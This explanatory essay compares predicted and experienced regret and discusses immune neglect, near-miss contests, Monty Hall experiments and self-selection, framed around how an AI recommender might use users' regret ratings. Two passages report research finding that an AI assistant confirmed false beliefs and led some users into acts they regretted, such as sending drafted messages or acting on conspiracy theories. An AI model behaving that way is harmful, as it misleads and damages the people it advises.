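# Predicted regret, felt regret and the psychological immune system

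## The two reports of regret and the decision that depends on them

Regret is the painful thought that one would be better off now if one had chosen differently, and it usually comes with some self-blame. People feel it after a decision has gone wrong. They also predict it beforehand, and the prediction often affects what they choose. Affective forecasting, the branch of psychology that studies how well people predict their own feelings, compares the two. Studies in this field usually find that people expect a bad outcome to hurt more, or for longer, than it does. The evidence on regret is more mixed, and at least one experiment found the opposite. This matters to anyone who builds a recommender system, because users who are asked about regret both before and after a choice may give quite different answers.

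### A move to another city

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether to leave a secure job for a post in another city. The assistant asks how much the user would regret the move if it went badly, on a scale from 1 (no regret) to 7 (extreme regret). The user answers 6 and moves, and it goes badly. A year later the assistant asks how much the user regrets having moved, and the user answers 3. Another user then asks much the same question, and the assistant has these two ratings to use in its answer.

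The assistant can learn from the 6 that this user, while still deciding, thought of a failed move as serious. The 6 doesn't measure how likely the move is to fail, since the question took failure as given. Part of it may not be a forecast either. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) suggests that people may overstate how long they would feel bad in order to brace themselves or to make themselves try harder. A user who says 6 might partly mean that they should look at the rents before deciding.

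The 3 comes from somebody who has lived through a failed move, which the next user has not. But a person could report a 3 for several reasons. The failure may have been milder than they had pictured. They may have got used to the new city, or come to think that the old job was never much good. Or the old employer may have laid off half its staff in the meantime, so that staying would have turned out no better. The next user would want to know which of these happened, because layoffs at the old firm are evidence about jobs of that kind, whereas a talent for making the best of things may be peculiar to the person who moved.

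One pair of answers from one person is weak evidence. An assistant with many users could in principle collect thousands of pairs, and many people do ask for advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a sample of a million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026. After filtering for unique users, about 639,000 remained, and in roughly 38,000 of these (6%) people wanted to know what they should do in their own lives. Work and career made up 26% of those, and Anthropic's examples of typical questions include whether to take a job or move far away. People also seem to act on the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it. Anthropic could not tell from its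 transcripts how people acted afterwards, and it proposes follow-up interviews to find out. Until somebody does that at scale, the assistant in the example will have many questions but very few later reports of regret like the 3.

### What counts as regret

*A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0* (Zeelenberg and Pieters, 2007) holds that people feel regret only if they helped cause the outcome and another decision would have turned out better, or seems as though it would have. If either condition is missing, a person can be miserable about an outcome without regretting anything.

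One such misery is disappointment, which people feel when an outcome falls short of what they expected, whether or not a better choice was open. Suppose the new office closes after six months and the old employer goes bankrupt the same spring. The user may be bitterly disappointed, but if those were the only two jobs on offer, they had no better choice. A low regret score would then be accurate, but it would not mean that the year had gone well.

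The two emotions do feel different, at least in memory. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) reports a study in which people recalled an occasion of intense regret or intense disappointment and rated the experience on a 9-point scale. The urge to kick oneself averaged 7.11 for regret and 5.16 for disappointment, and the feeling that one should have known better averaged 7.32 and 5.75. Powerlessness was higher for disappointment, at 7.08 against 5.84 for regret. Responsibility matters too. People expected somebody with a poor outcome to feel more regret if that person had chosen it and more disappointment if a random procedure had produced it. Zeelenberg and colleagues also note that among dissatisfied customers of service firms, regret led to switching providers and disappointment led to complaining. Still, the two emotions overlap a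 good deal. People recalling disappointment also rated "should have known better" above the midpoint of the scale, so a single rating of regret will probably pick up some of both.

Guilt is harder to separate from regret. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt*, gave 50 people a short story in which the reader leaves their shoes on the bathroom floor at night. In one version the reader trips over them and breaks a foot. In the other the reader's mother trips. On a scale from 0 to 10, guilt rose from 5.32 when the reader was hurt to 7.76 when the mother was. Regret rose from 6.28 to 7.16, a difference small enough to be chance with 25 people in each group. So people mostly keep the word "guilt" for harm to others, but use "regret" for harm to themselves as well. The two ratings were also more closely correlated when the mother was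 hurt (0.73) than when the reader was (0.33).

In the job move, if the user's partner gave up a good position to come along, the 3 may include some guilt about the partner, which the assistant cannot subtract. It would have to ask separately whether the user would be better off and whether anyone else fared badly. *The role of self-discrepancies in distinguishing regret from guilt*, a later pair of studies by Zhang, Zeelenberg and colleagues with 1,998 Chinese and American participants, found one further mark of regret: people felt more of it over falling short of the person they would like to be than over falling short of the person they ought to be.

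A user asked "How much do you regret moving?" also has to guess whether the question is about the outcome or about how they made the decision. Zeelenberg and Pieters treat these as separate kinds of regret. Someone may think the move was a reasonable gamble and still regret signing the contract without ever visiting the city.

### Predicted, felt and reported regret

Predicted regret is how much regret a person expects to feel if a choice turns out badly. Researchers mostly call it "anticipated regret", a phrase that can also cover regret someone feels now, while only thinking about the choice. The user's 6 is predicted regret because it rates how they expect to feel if the move fails.

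Felt regret, called "experienced regret" in the literature, is the regret a person has once the outcome is known. Nobody else can observe it. The assistant gets only reported regret, which is what the person says about felt regret when somebody asks, at a particular time and in particular words. It is easy to write "the user felt 3" when one knows only that the user said 3.

Reported regret can differ from felt regret because of how it is measured. Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, mention a dispute among researchers over whether people can match the word "regret" to what they feel, or whether a direct question also picks up disappointment. They also warn that when people are asked about the same emotion twice, the first answer can influence the second. This is a concern for the assistant, which asks twice, although a year between the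 questions presumably helps.

Another, more mundane reason is that people don't come back to the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for cases where the assistant had led people into false beliefs or into acts out of line with their own values. They treated expressions of regret as one sign of such acts, and found signs of them in 0.018% of conversations. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, exes or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted, then came back saying, in effect, that they regretted it at once or that the message had not sounded like them. Sharma and colleagues think their figure is probably a lower bound, because a person can act on the advice, regret it and never reopen the conversation, so silence is not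 evidence that someone felt no regret.

The forecast gap is predicted regret minus reported regret, for the same kind of outcome and on the same scale:

forecast gap = predicted regret − reported regret = 6 − 3 = 3

A positive gap means that the person predicted more regret than they later reported, and a negative gap means they predicted less. The gap is hard to interpret if the conditions in the definition aren't met. If the user had said 6 while imagining unemployment, and the move went badly only because the work was dull, the 6 and the 3 would concern different outcomes. The assistant also didn't say when the regret would be felt, so a user who took the question to be about the first month may have predicted that month's regret correctly.

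### Why the prediction may run high

Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strong, or how lasting, one's emotional reaction to an event will be. According to Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting*, people are rarely wrong about whether an event will feel good or bad, but they are worse at predicting how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. One of their examples is close to the job move, since it concerns where people have to live. College students predicted how happy they would be a year after being randomly assigned to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the assignment to make a large difference, but a year later the two groups were about equally happy.

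On this account, part of the reason is the psychological immune system, Gilbert and colleagues' collective name for mental processes that make bad outcomes hurt less. These include finding excuses, shifting blame, and concluding that one never much wanted what one failed to get. The name doesn't imply a single mechanism; the 1998 paper uses it to cover about ten older terms, including rationalization and dissonance reduction. Rationalization, which matters most for regret, is revising one's view of an outcome, or of one's own part in it, so that the choice looks better.

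Immune neglect is the failure to allow for these processes when predicting one's feelings. The user who says 6 pictures the failed move but not the explanations they will have found for it a year later. Gilbert and colleagues think this happens because the processes mostly work without people noticing. They expect immune neglect to inflate predictions only about bad events, because people try to repair a bad mood but seldom try to improve a good one.

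A positive forecast gap can have causes other than immune neglect. Gilbert and colleagues list five other reasons why people might overestimate how long a feeling will last. Forecasters may picture the wrong event, hold a false theory about what makes people unhappy, or exaggerate for effect, as the user with the 6 may have done. They may also start from the first shock and allow too little for the passing of time. Or they may forget that other things will be going on, an error researchers call focalism. For example, the user imagines a year of living with the failed move and leaves out new friends, dentist appointments and football. Adaptation, the fading of a feeling as a new situation becomes ordinary, can also lower a rating without any rationalizing.

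Most of this work measured happiness or general upset rather than regret specifically. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) found that contest losers and subway riders overestimated how much more regret they would feel after a near miss than after a clear one. Fernandez-Duque and Landers found the reverse in a similar contest without a consolation prize. People who had narrowly lost reported more regret than people who only imagined narrowly losing. A designer should therefore allow for people either overestimating or underestimating their regret.

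### Acting on the 6, or on the 3

The choice of number alone can change the assistant's advice. Suppose the next user puts the chance of a bad move at 40%, expects no regret if it goes well, and expects a mild regret of 2 for staying put. Suppose also that points above 1, the bottom of the scale, are amounts of regret that one can add and multiply. This is a crude assumption, but a recommender has to make some assumption of the kind. If the assistant uses the 6, moving carries an expected regret of 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, against 1 point for staying, so it advises the user to stay. If it uses the 3, moving carries only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points, so it advises moving. The 2 for staying is also a prediction, and nobody has checked it against experience.

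An assistant that bases its advice on the predicted regret of 6 may steer people away from choices they would have lived with easily. This mistake is hard to notice because a person who stays in the secure job never finds out how the move would have felt. Wilson and Gilbert give a medical example of the same error, in which patients with a severe digestive disorder underestimate how quickly they would adapt to an ostomy bag and may choose a worse treatment to avoid it. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, a paper with two studies of regret forecasts, concludes that people making decisions should discount the regret they foresee.

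Relying on the reported 3 creates a different problem. The move went badly, but if the assistant scores its advice by the regret that remains after a year, it may count the user's making peace with a bad outcome as a success and recommend the same move to the next person with more confidence. The user's recovery was real and has some value, but the assistant's advice did not produce it. There is a further, partly philosophical dispute about whether the person who predicted the 6 or the person who reported the 3 has the better claim to decide.

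People can also feel little regret about a bad outcome because they have not recognised it as bad. Besides the users who regretted their messages, Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted false beliefs the assistant had confirmed, or had acted on them. In one group of about 50 such cases, people had ended relationships, sent accusing messages or cancelled subscriptions because of conspiracy theories, and some had lost money or were in legal trouble. Most of them still believed the theory and voiced no regret. If the assistant had asked them to rate their regret from 1 to 7, many would probably have given a low number.

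## Comparing predicted regret with felt regret

Researchers have compared predicted regret with later reports of regret in two ways. In one experiment, the gap between predicted and reported regret was about three times as large with one method as with the other.

### Asking the same people twice, or asking two groups

In a within-person design, the same people predict their regret and later report it, as the user with the job move did. This design handles differences in how people use the scale well, because someone who rates everything a 6 will do so both times. It also gives researchers a pair of answers from each person, so they can check whether the people who predicted the most regret later reported the most, which averages alone cannot show.

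The weakness is that the first answer can influence the second. Picturing a failed move beforehand may change how bad a user feels about it afterward, and people may also want their two answers to look consistent. Buchanan, Buchanan and Kadey (2019) raised both possibilities about their own experiment in *Predicting with your head, not your heart*.

In a between-group design, one group predicts how much regret an outcome would cause, and a different group experiences the outcome and reports how much regret they feel. Each person answers only once, so nobody can copy an earlier answer. But the groups have to be otherwise alike, which normally requires random assignment, and the researcher can compare only the groups' averages, not each person's prediction with their own later regret. Both groups also have to take the event equally seriously. People who know a contest is imaginary may not try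 hard to picture losing it, and so may predict too little regret.

Neither design helps if people picture the wrong event. In the experiment by Buchanan and colleagues, players lost a puzzle game. The researchers point out that some predictors may have expected an easy puzzle, and so a lot of self-blame, when players found it hard. Others may have made the opposite mistake. The researchers count these mistakes as part of the forecasting error rather than as a flaw in the method, which seems right if the aim is to measure how well people predict. Researchers who want to know how well people predict their reaction to a particular outcome should describe that outcome before asking.

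The prediction also has to be recorded before the outcome. PsyPost describes four studies that compared people's actual predictions with what they later remembered predicting. In one, 19 Philadelphia Eagles fans said before the 2005 Super Bowl how happy they would be if their team lost. After the loss, they said how happy they were and how happy they remembered expecting to be. People tend to remember their forecasts as closer to their present feelings than they were. An assistant that asked only a year later, "How much did you expect to regret this?", would therefore probably underestimate the gap between predicted and felt regret.

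### Near misses in a contest and on the subway

The best-known experiments on regret forecasts are the four in *Looking forward to looking backward*. They include a contest modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*. People arranged household products in order of price in two different ways, then chose the arrangement they thought more likely to be right. The prize was a long-sleeved Harvard T-shirt worth $40. Some people predicted how much regret they would feel if the arrangement they had turned down was correct (a near miss), and others predicted how much they would feel if both were wrong (a clear loss). Separate groups received one of these results and rated their regret three minutes later.

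The predictors expected a near miss to bring more regret than a clear loss, but people who had actually lost by a near miss reported no more regret than those who had lost clearly. In the three subway studies, riders who had narrowly missed a train also reported no more regret than riders who had missed it by a wide margin. Riders interviewed before the train came had expected a clear difference in regret, and they also overestimated the effect on self-blame. Gilbert and his co-authors concluded that people who pay to avoid future regret may be buying "emotional insurance that they do not actually need".

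What people overestimated here was a difference between two kinds of loss, and a recommender would usually want to know about one kind at a time. The two are connected by simple arithmetic. Write P for the average prediction and R for the average report:

overestimate of the near-miss effect = (P near − P clear) − (R near − R clear)

= (P near − R near) − (P clear − R clear)

= forecast gap for a near miss − forecast gap for a clear loss

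Suppose people predict regret of 5 after a near miss and 3 after a clear loss, and both groups later report 5. They overestimated the near-miss effect by 2 points, but they predicted the right amount of regret for near misses and too little for clear losses. An assistant that lowered every prediction would make both less accurate. So the main result of the 2004 experiments doesn't by itself show that people predict too much regret.

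In a later Japanese experiment, *Overestimation of anticipated and experienced regret after negative feedback*, Dohke and Murata (2009) looked at each kind of loss separately. They gave people a quiz with an attractive prize and told them either that they had nearly won or that they had clearly lost. Half of the participants predicted how much regret they would feel immediately after the result and ten minutes later, and the other half reported their regret at those times. Predictions were higher than reports at both times after a near win, but not after a clear loss.

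The immediate rating also helps narrow down the cause of the gap. If people had predicted their initial regret correctly and only underestimated how fast it would fade, the gap should have been absent at first and appeared by the tenth minute. Dohke and Murata found it immediately, so either people mispredict the initial regret, or whatever reduces it works within moments.

In the subway studies, unlike in the contests, nobody assigned riders to miss their trains narrowly or widely, so the two groups may have differed beforehand. Fernandez-Duque and Landers add that riders could earn money by answering the questionnaire, which may have made missing the train seem less of a loss. However, regret over a real train is closer to what a recommender deals with than regret over a T-shirt.

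### Choosing the wrong door

The clearest figures come from Buchanan and colleagues, who used the Monty Hall game. A player picks one of three doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the others. The host opens one of the other doors to show a goat, and the player may then stay or switch. Winning the pretend car earned an entry in a draw for a $25 restaurant gift card. The researchers rigged the game so that everybody lost.

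In the first study, 51 students spent 90 seconds imagining the loss and writing about it, then predicted their regret on ten items rated from 1 to 7. They played, lost, and rated their actual regret on the same items. The average prediction was 4.22 and the average report was 4.01, a small but statistically significant gap of 0.21 (p = 0.03). Another 49 people played without predicting anything. Their average reported regret was 3.52, which is 0.70 below the average prediction, or 0.58 of a standard deviation.

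People who had predicted their regret later reported about half a point more of it than people who had only played. Perhaps they were sticking to their earlier answers, or perhaps picturing the loss made it worse. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers recruited the second group separately rather than assigning people at random. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations suggests that the difference is of borderline statistical significance (p about 0.05). If predicting does raise later reports of regret, an assistant that asks every user for a prediction will record too small a gap between predicted and felt regret. It could test for this by asking a random half of its users to predict and comparing the two halves' later reports.

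The second study did assign its 76 students at random. Those who only predicted averaged 4.25 and those who only played averaged 3.34, a gap of 0.91, or 0.87 standard deviations. The larger gap in the first study was therefore probably not due only to how its participants were recruited.

Five of the ten items are about feelings, such as wanting to kick oneself, and five are about thoughts, such as believing that another choice would have gone better. Nearly all the reliable prediction error was on the feeling items. In the second study, people predicted 3.55 on the feeling items, and players reported 2.27. On the thought items, people predicted 4.94 and players reported 4.41, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first study, people also overpredicted their feelings more than their thoughts, by 0.33 compared with 0.09, but the difference between those two errors could be due to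 chance.

This pattern makes sense because anyone can work out in advance that, if they lose, another door would have been better, but it is harder to know how much that thought will hurt. In the same way, the user with the job offer might correctly foresee thinking "I should have stayed" but be wrong about how often they would lie awake over it. A single question about regret doesn't separate the thought from the distress, so the measured gap between predicted and felt regret may depend on which one the user has in mind.

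Small changes to the instructions also had a large effect. In the second study, half of the predictors first wrote about the feelings they would have, and the other half wrote about the thoughts they would have. The feelings group predicted 4.66 and the thoughts group 3.82. Only the feelings group clearly overpredicted. The thoughts group still predicted 0.48 more than players reported, but with about 25 people in each group, the study was too small to show whether that difference was real.

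These results concern only regret over a chance at a gift card, which Buchanan and colleagues say is unlike regret over serious decisions. They are good evidence of a gap between predicted and felt regret, but a weak guide to how large it would be for somebody who has sold their house.

### The experiment that came out the other way

Fernandez-Duque and Landers suspected that the 2004 contest had made regret too easy to escape. Its losers received a consolation prize, a Harvard decal worth about $1, and could tell themselves that they had at least won something. So the two researchers ran a similar pricing contest with a prize of $10 and nothing for losers. They asked for the regret rating immediately, as a mark on a line 225 millimetres long. These were the average ratings after they had excluded people who doubted what they had been told:

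| Result of the contest | Imagined regret (mm) | Reported regret (mm) | Forecast gap (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 104.4 | 145.5 | −41.1 |
| Clear loss | 69.3 | 66.1 | +3.2 |

People who had suffered a near miss reported far more regret than others predicted (p = 0.02). For a clear loss, predicted and reported regret were roughly the same.

One objection is that the imaginers knew nothing was at stake. To address this, the two researchers ran another small group as real contestants, who predicted their regret before learning any result. The published statistics suggest there were nine of them, and they predicted even less regret, 86.7 on average.

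Behaviour in a second task gave the ratings some support. Everyone played a card game in which nine cards out of ten won a dollar each and the tenth lost everything. After turning over as many cards as they had planned, players could stop or risk one more. Of the 18 people who had experienced a near miss, 14 stopped, compared with 6 of the 18 who had imagined one. After a clear loss, real or imagined, about half stopped. People seem to have become more cautious after feeling regret, which suggests that their high ratings did not just reflect how they used the scale. However, the groups were small, and a test across all four fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

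The bigger problem is who was left out. To stage a near miss, the researchers had to tell people that their rejected arrangement of seven products was exactly right, which is unlikely. Of the 30 people who received this news, 12 said at the end of the session that they hadn't believed some part of the set-up, for example that the games were fair or that they would be paid. Fernandez-Duque and Landers removed all 12. These sceptics had reported an average regret of 95, against 145.5 for the 18 believers. Putting them back gives

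(18 × 145.5 + 12 × 95) ÷ 30 ≈ 125

The gap then shrinks from −41 to about −21. Estimated from the published figures, the probability of a difference this large occurring by chance is about one in five. The comparison with the nine real contestants, whose figure was 86.7, is slightly stronger, with a probability of about one in twelve. Both estimates are approximate because the researchers also excluded four sceptics from the group that imagined a near miss, without reporting their ratings.

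There is a fair case for leaving the sceptics out, since someone who thinks the result is fake has no reason to regret their choice, and their rating does not measure regret over a near miss. But they voiced their doubts only after they had lost and rated their regret, and believing a contest was rigged makes losing it easier to bear. If some of the 12 came to doubt the contest because they had lost it so narrowly, then leaving them out excluded the people who had most successfully explained the loss away, which would raise the average regret. The experiment cannot distinguish people who saw through the set-up from people who consoled themselves by doubting it.

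Even with everyone included, the results don't suggest that people overpredicted their regret. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against a universal rule that people overpredict regret, and weak evidence that they typically underpredict it.

It is also unclear why the two contests gave different results. Fernandez-Duque and Landers favour the consolation prize as the explanation, and mention the three-minute delay as a second possibility. The delay can't be the whole explanation, since Dohke and Murata found overprediction without one. The missing consolation prize doesn't seem to be enough either. Players in the Monty Hall experiments rated their regret right after losing, and the researchers describe no consolation prize. These players had also had a near miss, in a sense, because once the host has shown a goat, the car must be behind one of the two remaining doors, so a player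 who loses has always turned down the winning door. Yet people still overpredicted regret. One remaining difference is that picking a door feels like luck, whereas ordering prices feels like a test of knowledge and leaves more room for self-blame. But the Japanese quiz was presumably a test of knowledge too. The most helpful experiment would be the one Fernandez-Duque and Landers proposed, which varies the consolation prize and keeps everything else the same.

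### Regret after negotiations, grades and advice

Sevdalis and Harvey's *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* moved away from staged contests. In its first study, people who unexpectedly failed in a negotiation after making reasonably high offers reported less regret than they had predicted. In the second, students whose marks were better than they had expected overpredicted their rejoicing and slightly underpredicted their regret.

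The result for grades looks like a mild counterexample. These students had received good news, so any regret they felt was presumably about something like missing a still better mark, and that kind of regret is easy to overlook when imagining a success. The question "How much would you regret this if it went badly?" in a recommender is about a bad outcome, so it is closer to the failed negotiation.

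In 2002, Crawford, McConnell and colleagues studied regret, compliance and resistance to other people's suggestions, and their result is more troubling for an assistant. According to Fernandez-Duque and Landers, people underestimate how much they will regret following bad advice and overestimate how much they will regret refusing good advice. Fernandez-Duque and Landers give no averages, so the size of either error is unclear.

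Both errors favor following advice. Suppose an assistant recommends the move. The user imagines rejecting the advice and missing out, and predicts a regret of 6 where they would later report 4. They also imagine following it and failing, and predict 3 where they would later report 5. So following the advice seems safer to them, although their later reports would make it look riskier. The numbers are invented, but the direction of each error matches the findings. Asking users to imagine their regret could therefore make them more compliant than their own experience would justify.

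One possible reason that following bad advice hurts more than people expect is that they count on being able to blame the adviser. In her doctoral thesis, Stager (2010) found that people anticipated more regret from failing a task alone than from failing it as part of a group, and suggested that a group gives people someone else to blame. If people expect the same relief from an adviser but then blame themselves for listening, they will feel more regret than they predicted. This is a guess, and the two studies were not designed to test it together.

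Fernandez-Duque and Landers reviewed the research in 2008 and thought that studies in natural settings had consistently found that people overpredict their first reaction, while laboratory experiments, including their own, had given more variable results. Later laboratory studies by Dohke and Murata and by Buchanan and colleagues both found overprediction, so the laboratory evidence now also tends to show it, though in small samples of people losing small prizes.

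### Everyday decisions, and who is left to report

Regret is harder to compare outside the laboratory because people choose which risks to take. In *Regulation of Experienced and Anticipated Regret in Daily Decision Making*, Bjälkebring, Västfjäll and colleagues (2016) had 108 people keep a web diary for eight days. Each day, participants rated their regret over one decision they had made and forecast their regret over one they had yet to make. They forecast regret for 70% of future decisions and felt it for 30% of past ones.

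The diary paired a past decision with a future one, and the two could be different decisions or even different kinds of decision. Somebody might write about yesterday's lunch and tomorrow's talk with the landlord. The percentages therefore don't establish that people expect regret more than twice as often as they have it. They also measure how often people had any regret, so they can't show whether it was weaker than expected. And if some people took the question about the future to mean "if this goes badly", both figures could be right, because a person can expect to regret most decisions if they fail and then find that most of them don't fail.

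People also act on their forecasts. Bjälkebring and colleagues found that participants used strategies to prevent regret as well as to reduce it afterwards. In a related study of different age groups, Bjälkebring and Västfjäll linked older adults' lower anticipated regret partly to delaying decisions. If a forecast of regret leads someone to wait, or to visit the city before signing, it may fail to come true because it helped them avoid the regret.

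Forecasts of regret also affect who takes the risk. According to the research summarised in *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?*, people avoid outcomes they expect to regret. *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?* (2025) likewise describes anticipated regret as leading people to weigh their options carefully and avoid bad outcomes. For example, Buchanan and colleagues cite a study in which teenagers' intentions to smoke predicted whether they started, but only if they anticipated little or no regret. Most of those who expected to regret smoking didn't start, so they couldn't later be asked how much they regretted it.

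This self-selection can create a forecast gap out of perfectly accurate predictions. Suppose that 100 users are considering a move to another city. Half of them would feel a regret of 6 if it failed and half a regret of 3, and they all know this about themselves. The average prediction is 4.5. Because regret puts people off, only 10 of the first half move, compared with 40 of the second half, and suppose that every move goes badly. The average report is then

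(10 × 6 + 40 × 3) ÷ 50 = 3.6

The assistant measures a gap of 0.9, although nobody has made a mistake. If it reduced everyone's predictions by 0.9, it would be wrong about every user.

Comparing each mover's report with that same mover's prediction removes this error, because the 50 movers had also predicted 3.6 on average, but it introduces another. Suppose two users would each feel a regret of 4 after a failed move. One predicts 6 and stays at home, and the other predicts 2 and goes. Their predictions average 4, which is correct. The assistant hears only from the one who went, who predicted 2 and reports 4, so it concludes that people predict too little regret. In general, people who underestimate how much they would regret a choice are more likely to go ahead with it. An assistant that compares predictions with reports only for users who took the risk may therefore miss a real tendency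 to overpredict regret.

Self-selection of this kind doesn't explain the contest and game-show results, because the experimenters decided who lost. But it is a serious problem for the figures a recommender would collect in ordinary use, because the recommender can't send people to other cities at random. It can at least keep the predictions of users who decided against moving and compare them with the predictions of users who moved.

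### A dispute about the question

Levine and colleagues raised a different objection in 2012 to much of the wider evidence that people overestimate their emotions. They argued that many of the errors came from how researchers worded their questions. As Buchanan and colleagues explain it, predictors said how a particular event would make them feel, while people who had been through the event rated their feelings in general, which many other things affect. Someone could therefore predict their reaction to the event perfectly and still seem to have overestimated it.

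For example, suppose the assistant asks "How unhappy would you be about a failed move?" and a year later asks "How unhappy are you these days?" The user may be as unhappy about the move as they predicted, but happier overall because they have a new baby and their football team is doing well. The difference between the two answers would not show that the prediction was wrong.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 in *The impact bias is alive and well*. The dispute is partly about which errors should count. Suppose a researcher asks predictors about their general happiness, and they answer as though the failed move would be the only thing on their minds. This could be called a misunderstanding of the question, or it could be called focalism, which Wilson and Gilbert have proposed all along as one cause of the impact bias. A person who turns down a job because they picture a year of nothing but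 failure has made a real mistake under either description.

Some studies are less open to the objection. A 2022 review of affective forecasting for the Happier Lives Institute describes kidney patients who predicted that their quality of life would be about 25 points higher, out of 100, a year after a transplant. It rose by about 15. Both figures concern quality of life as a whole, so a switch from a specific question to a general one can't easily explain the difference. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* (2022) measured emotions before and after decisions about allocation. When the outcome was bad, the average rating in one study of 42 people was 6.29 for anticipated emotion and 5.78 for reported emotion. In another study, of 96 people, the averages were 6.01 and 5.52. The gaps were modest, at 0.34 and 0.41 of a standard deviation, and they concern emotion in general rather than regret.

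Regret is easier to defend against the objection than happiness is, because it is nearly always regret about something. "How much do you regret moving?" refers to the move whether someone answers before or after it. Buchanan and colleagues made sure of this by asking both predictors and players about "this situation". They still found that people overpredicted regret, both when the same people answered twice and when one group predicted and another reported what they felt. Fernandez-Duque and Landers also used one scale for everyone, but found that people underpredicted regret. So the wording of the question doesn't seem to determine whether people overpredict or underpredict.

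The 2004 contest may be more exposed to this problem. According to Fernandez-Duque and Landers, its participants also rated their regret before the contest began, and the researchers measured later ratings against that baseline. Since the contest hadn't happened yet, the first rating must have concerned whatever the person regretted at the time. If the losers took the later question in the same general sense, other regrets could have obscured the difference between a near miss and a clear loss, while the predictors were thinking only of the contest. It is uncertain whether this happened, but the possibility is a reason to give more weight to the Monty Hall figures. The assistant should therefore use the same words both times and name the decision in them.

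Researchers also disagree about what makes a prediction accurate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* describes a reanalysis of 16 studies with 1,074 participants by the psychologist Sam Gosling and a colleague. They found that people's predictions did better when judged by how they ranked people within the group than by their average error. For example, three people might predict 6, 5 and 4 and later report 4, 3 and 2. Each prediction is 2 points too high, but together they put the three people in the right order. Gosling gives the example of a clinic whose clients are generally less upset by a positive HIV test than they expected. Their predictions could still help the clinic work out who will most need a counsellor.

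In the first Monty Hall study, predicted and reported regret correlated strongly (0.78), although some of the correlation may come from people repeating their earlier answers. An assistant might therefore learn more from comparing users' predictions than from any single prediction. If one user predicts a regret of 6 and another predicts 3, the first will probably regret a failed move more, even if both regret it less than they expected.

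## What lowers regret after a bad outcome

A year after a failed move, the user who predicted a regret of 6 reports a 3. They may have blamed somebody else, come to like the new city, found other things to think about, or got used to it. The difference matters because some of these leave a person better off, while others may do little more than change how the person explains what happened. Much of the evidence comes from the six studies of immune neglect that Gilbert and colleagues published in 1998. Those studies measured happiness or upset, not regret, so they bear on regret only if the same processes lower both upset and regret.

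### Recovery is faster than people predict

Three of the studies took place outside the laboratory and compared predicted with reported happiness, on a scale from 1 to 7, after good and bad events. In the breakup study, students who had never been through a breakup predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and single students predicted the effect of a new relationship. In the tenure study, assistant professors at the University of Texas predicted how happy they would be after getting or being refused a permanent post. The third study followed voters in the 1994 election for governor of Texas.

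| Event | Predicted after bad result | Reported after bad result | Predicted after good result | Reported after good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakup, or new relationship | 3.89 | 5.42 | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Tenure decision, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure decision, years six to ten | 4.97 | 5.23 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Election, one month later | 4.07 | 5.33 | 4.90 | 4.40 |

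The professors predicted that over the first five years they would be about two and a half points less happy if they were denied tenure than if they got it. Among people who had already been through the decision, the difference was about half a point, which could be due to chance.

Each study has a weakness that another partly makes up for. Students who imagined a breakup may have pictured being left, whereas some of those who reported on a real one had ended the relationship themselves. The tenure study avoids this problem because nobody wants to be refused tenure, but only seven people who had been refused in the previous five years replied. The professors who most dreaded a refusal may also have worked hardest to avoid one, just as users who dread a failed move stay where they are. The election study avoids this self-selection because the same voters predicted their feelings and later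 reported them, and none of them could decide the result. But the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57 voters by telephone.

Across the three studies, people clearly overestimated how long bad events would affect them but hardly overestimated the effect of good ones. Immune neglect would produce this pattern, since people don't need to defend themselves against good news. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the pattern could also arise because losing a partner or a job seems a bigger event than gaining one. But the professors did overestimate how happy tenure would make them in the first five years, so immune neglect doesn't explain all the errors.

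### A verdict from a computer

The other three studies varied how easily people could explain a bad event away. In one, students read descriptions of three personality types: mundane, good and extraordinary. Half of the students then received a slip of paper that classified them as mundane. About thirty seconds later, an experimenter told some of them that a computer program had made the classification, and others that two experienced clinicians had discussed their answers and agreed on it. After five minutes alone, these students rated their happiness from 1 to 7. The other half received no classification and predicted how they would feel five minutes after receiving one.

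The researchers assumed that a program would be easier to dismiss than two experts in agreement. They expected this to matter only to students who thought well of themselves. The others would half expect to be called mundane, and so would have little hurt to get rid of. These were the averages for students with a high opinion of themselves:

| Source of the verdict | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
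|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 3.40 (5 people) | 5.31 (13 people) |
| Two clinicians | 4.36 (11 people) | 3.80 (5 people) |

Students were about a point and a half happier after the computer's verdict than after the clinicians', which the predictors did not expect. If anything, they expected to feel better after the clinicians' verdict, though that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.22). Among students with a lower opinion of themselves, the source made no real difference to predicted or reported happiness.

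The students overestimated their unhappiness only when they had an easy excuse. Those who heard from the clinicians felt slightly worse than the predictors expected, but the sample was too small for this difference to mean much. On this account, the gap between predicted and felt unhappiness depends on the event as well as the person, and a bad outcome with no excuse might hurt about as much as people predict.

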